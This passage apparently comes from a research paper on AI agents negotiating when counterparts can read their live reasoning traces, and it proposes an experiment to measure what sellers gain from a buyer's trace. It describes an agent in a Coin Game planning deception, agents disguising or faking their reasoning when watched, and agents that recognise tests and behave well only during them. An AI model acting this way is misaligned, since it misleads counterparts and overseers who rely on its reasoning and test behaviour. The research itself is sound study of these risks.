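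In a single game, the counterpart has no reason to cooperate. It gains a point by defecting whatever it reads, so an agent whose trace shows that it will definitely cooperate can be exploited. Tennenholtz's programs avoid this because each player can see that the other's program will punish defection. Live traces can't work in quite the same way, because two agents reasoning at the same time can't both wait to read the other's conclusion.

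Agents may also write differently if they know that counterparts can read their reasoning. The deceptive agent in the Coin Game described its plan openly in text that its opponent couldn't see. If the opponent could have read that text, the agent would have had a reason to disguise the plan as well as the code. A buyer with a limit of \$90 could likewise write that it will never pay more than \$70, and its trace would then be cheap talk.

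An operator could offer stronger evidence by sharing the model's weights and prompt, so that a counterpart could run the agent and see how it responds. But a counterpart with a copy could train against it, as Piche and colleagues' attackers did against GPT-OSS-120B. Testing the agent without seeing its weights is safer for the operator but less convincing. Duclaux and colleagues point out that an agent able to recognise a test can behave well during it and differently afterwards.

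Researchers could measure how much a seller gains from reading a buyer's live trace by having the same pair negotiate under three conditions. The seller would see no trace, the buyer's real trace, or a trace of the same length from a buyer with a different limit. The difference in price between the first two conditions would show how much the seller gains at the buyer's expense. The third would show whether sellers respond to the limit in the trace or just to having more text to read. Researchers could also tell only some of the buyers that the seller can see their reasoning, to test whether those buyers tailor it to the seller.
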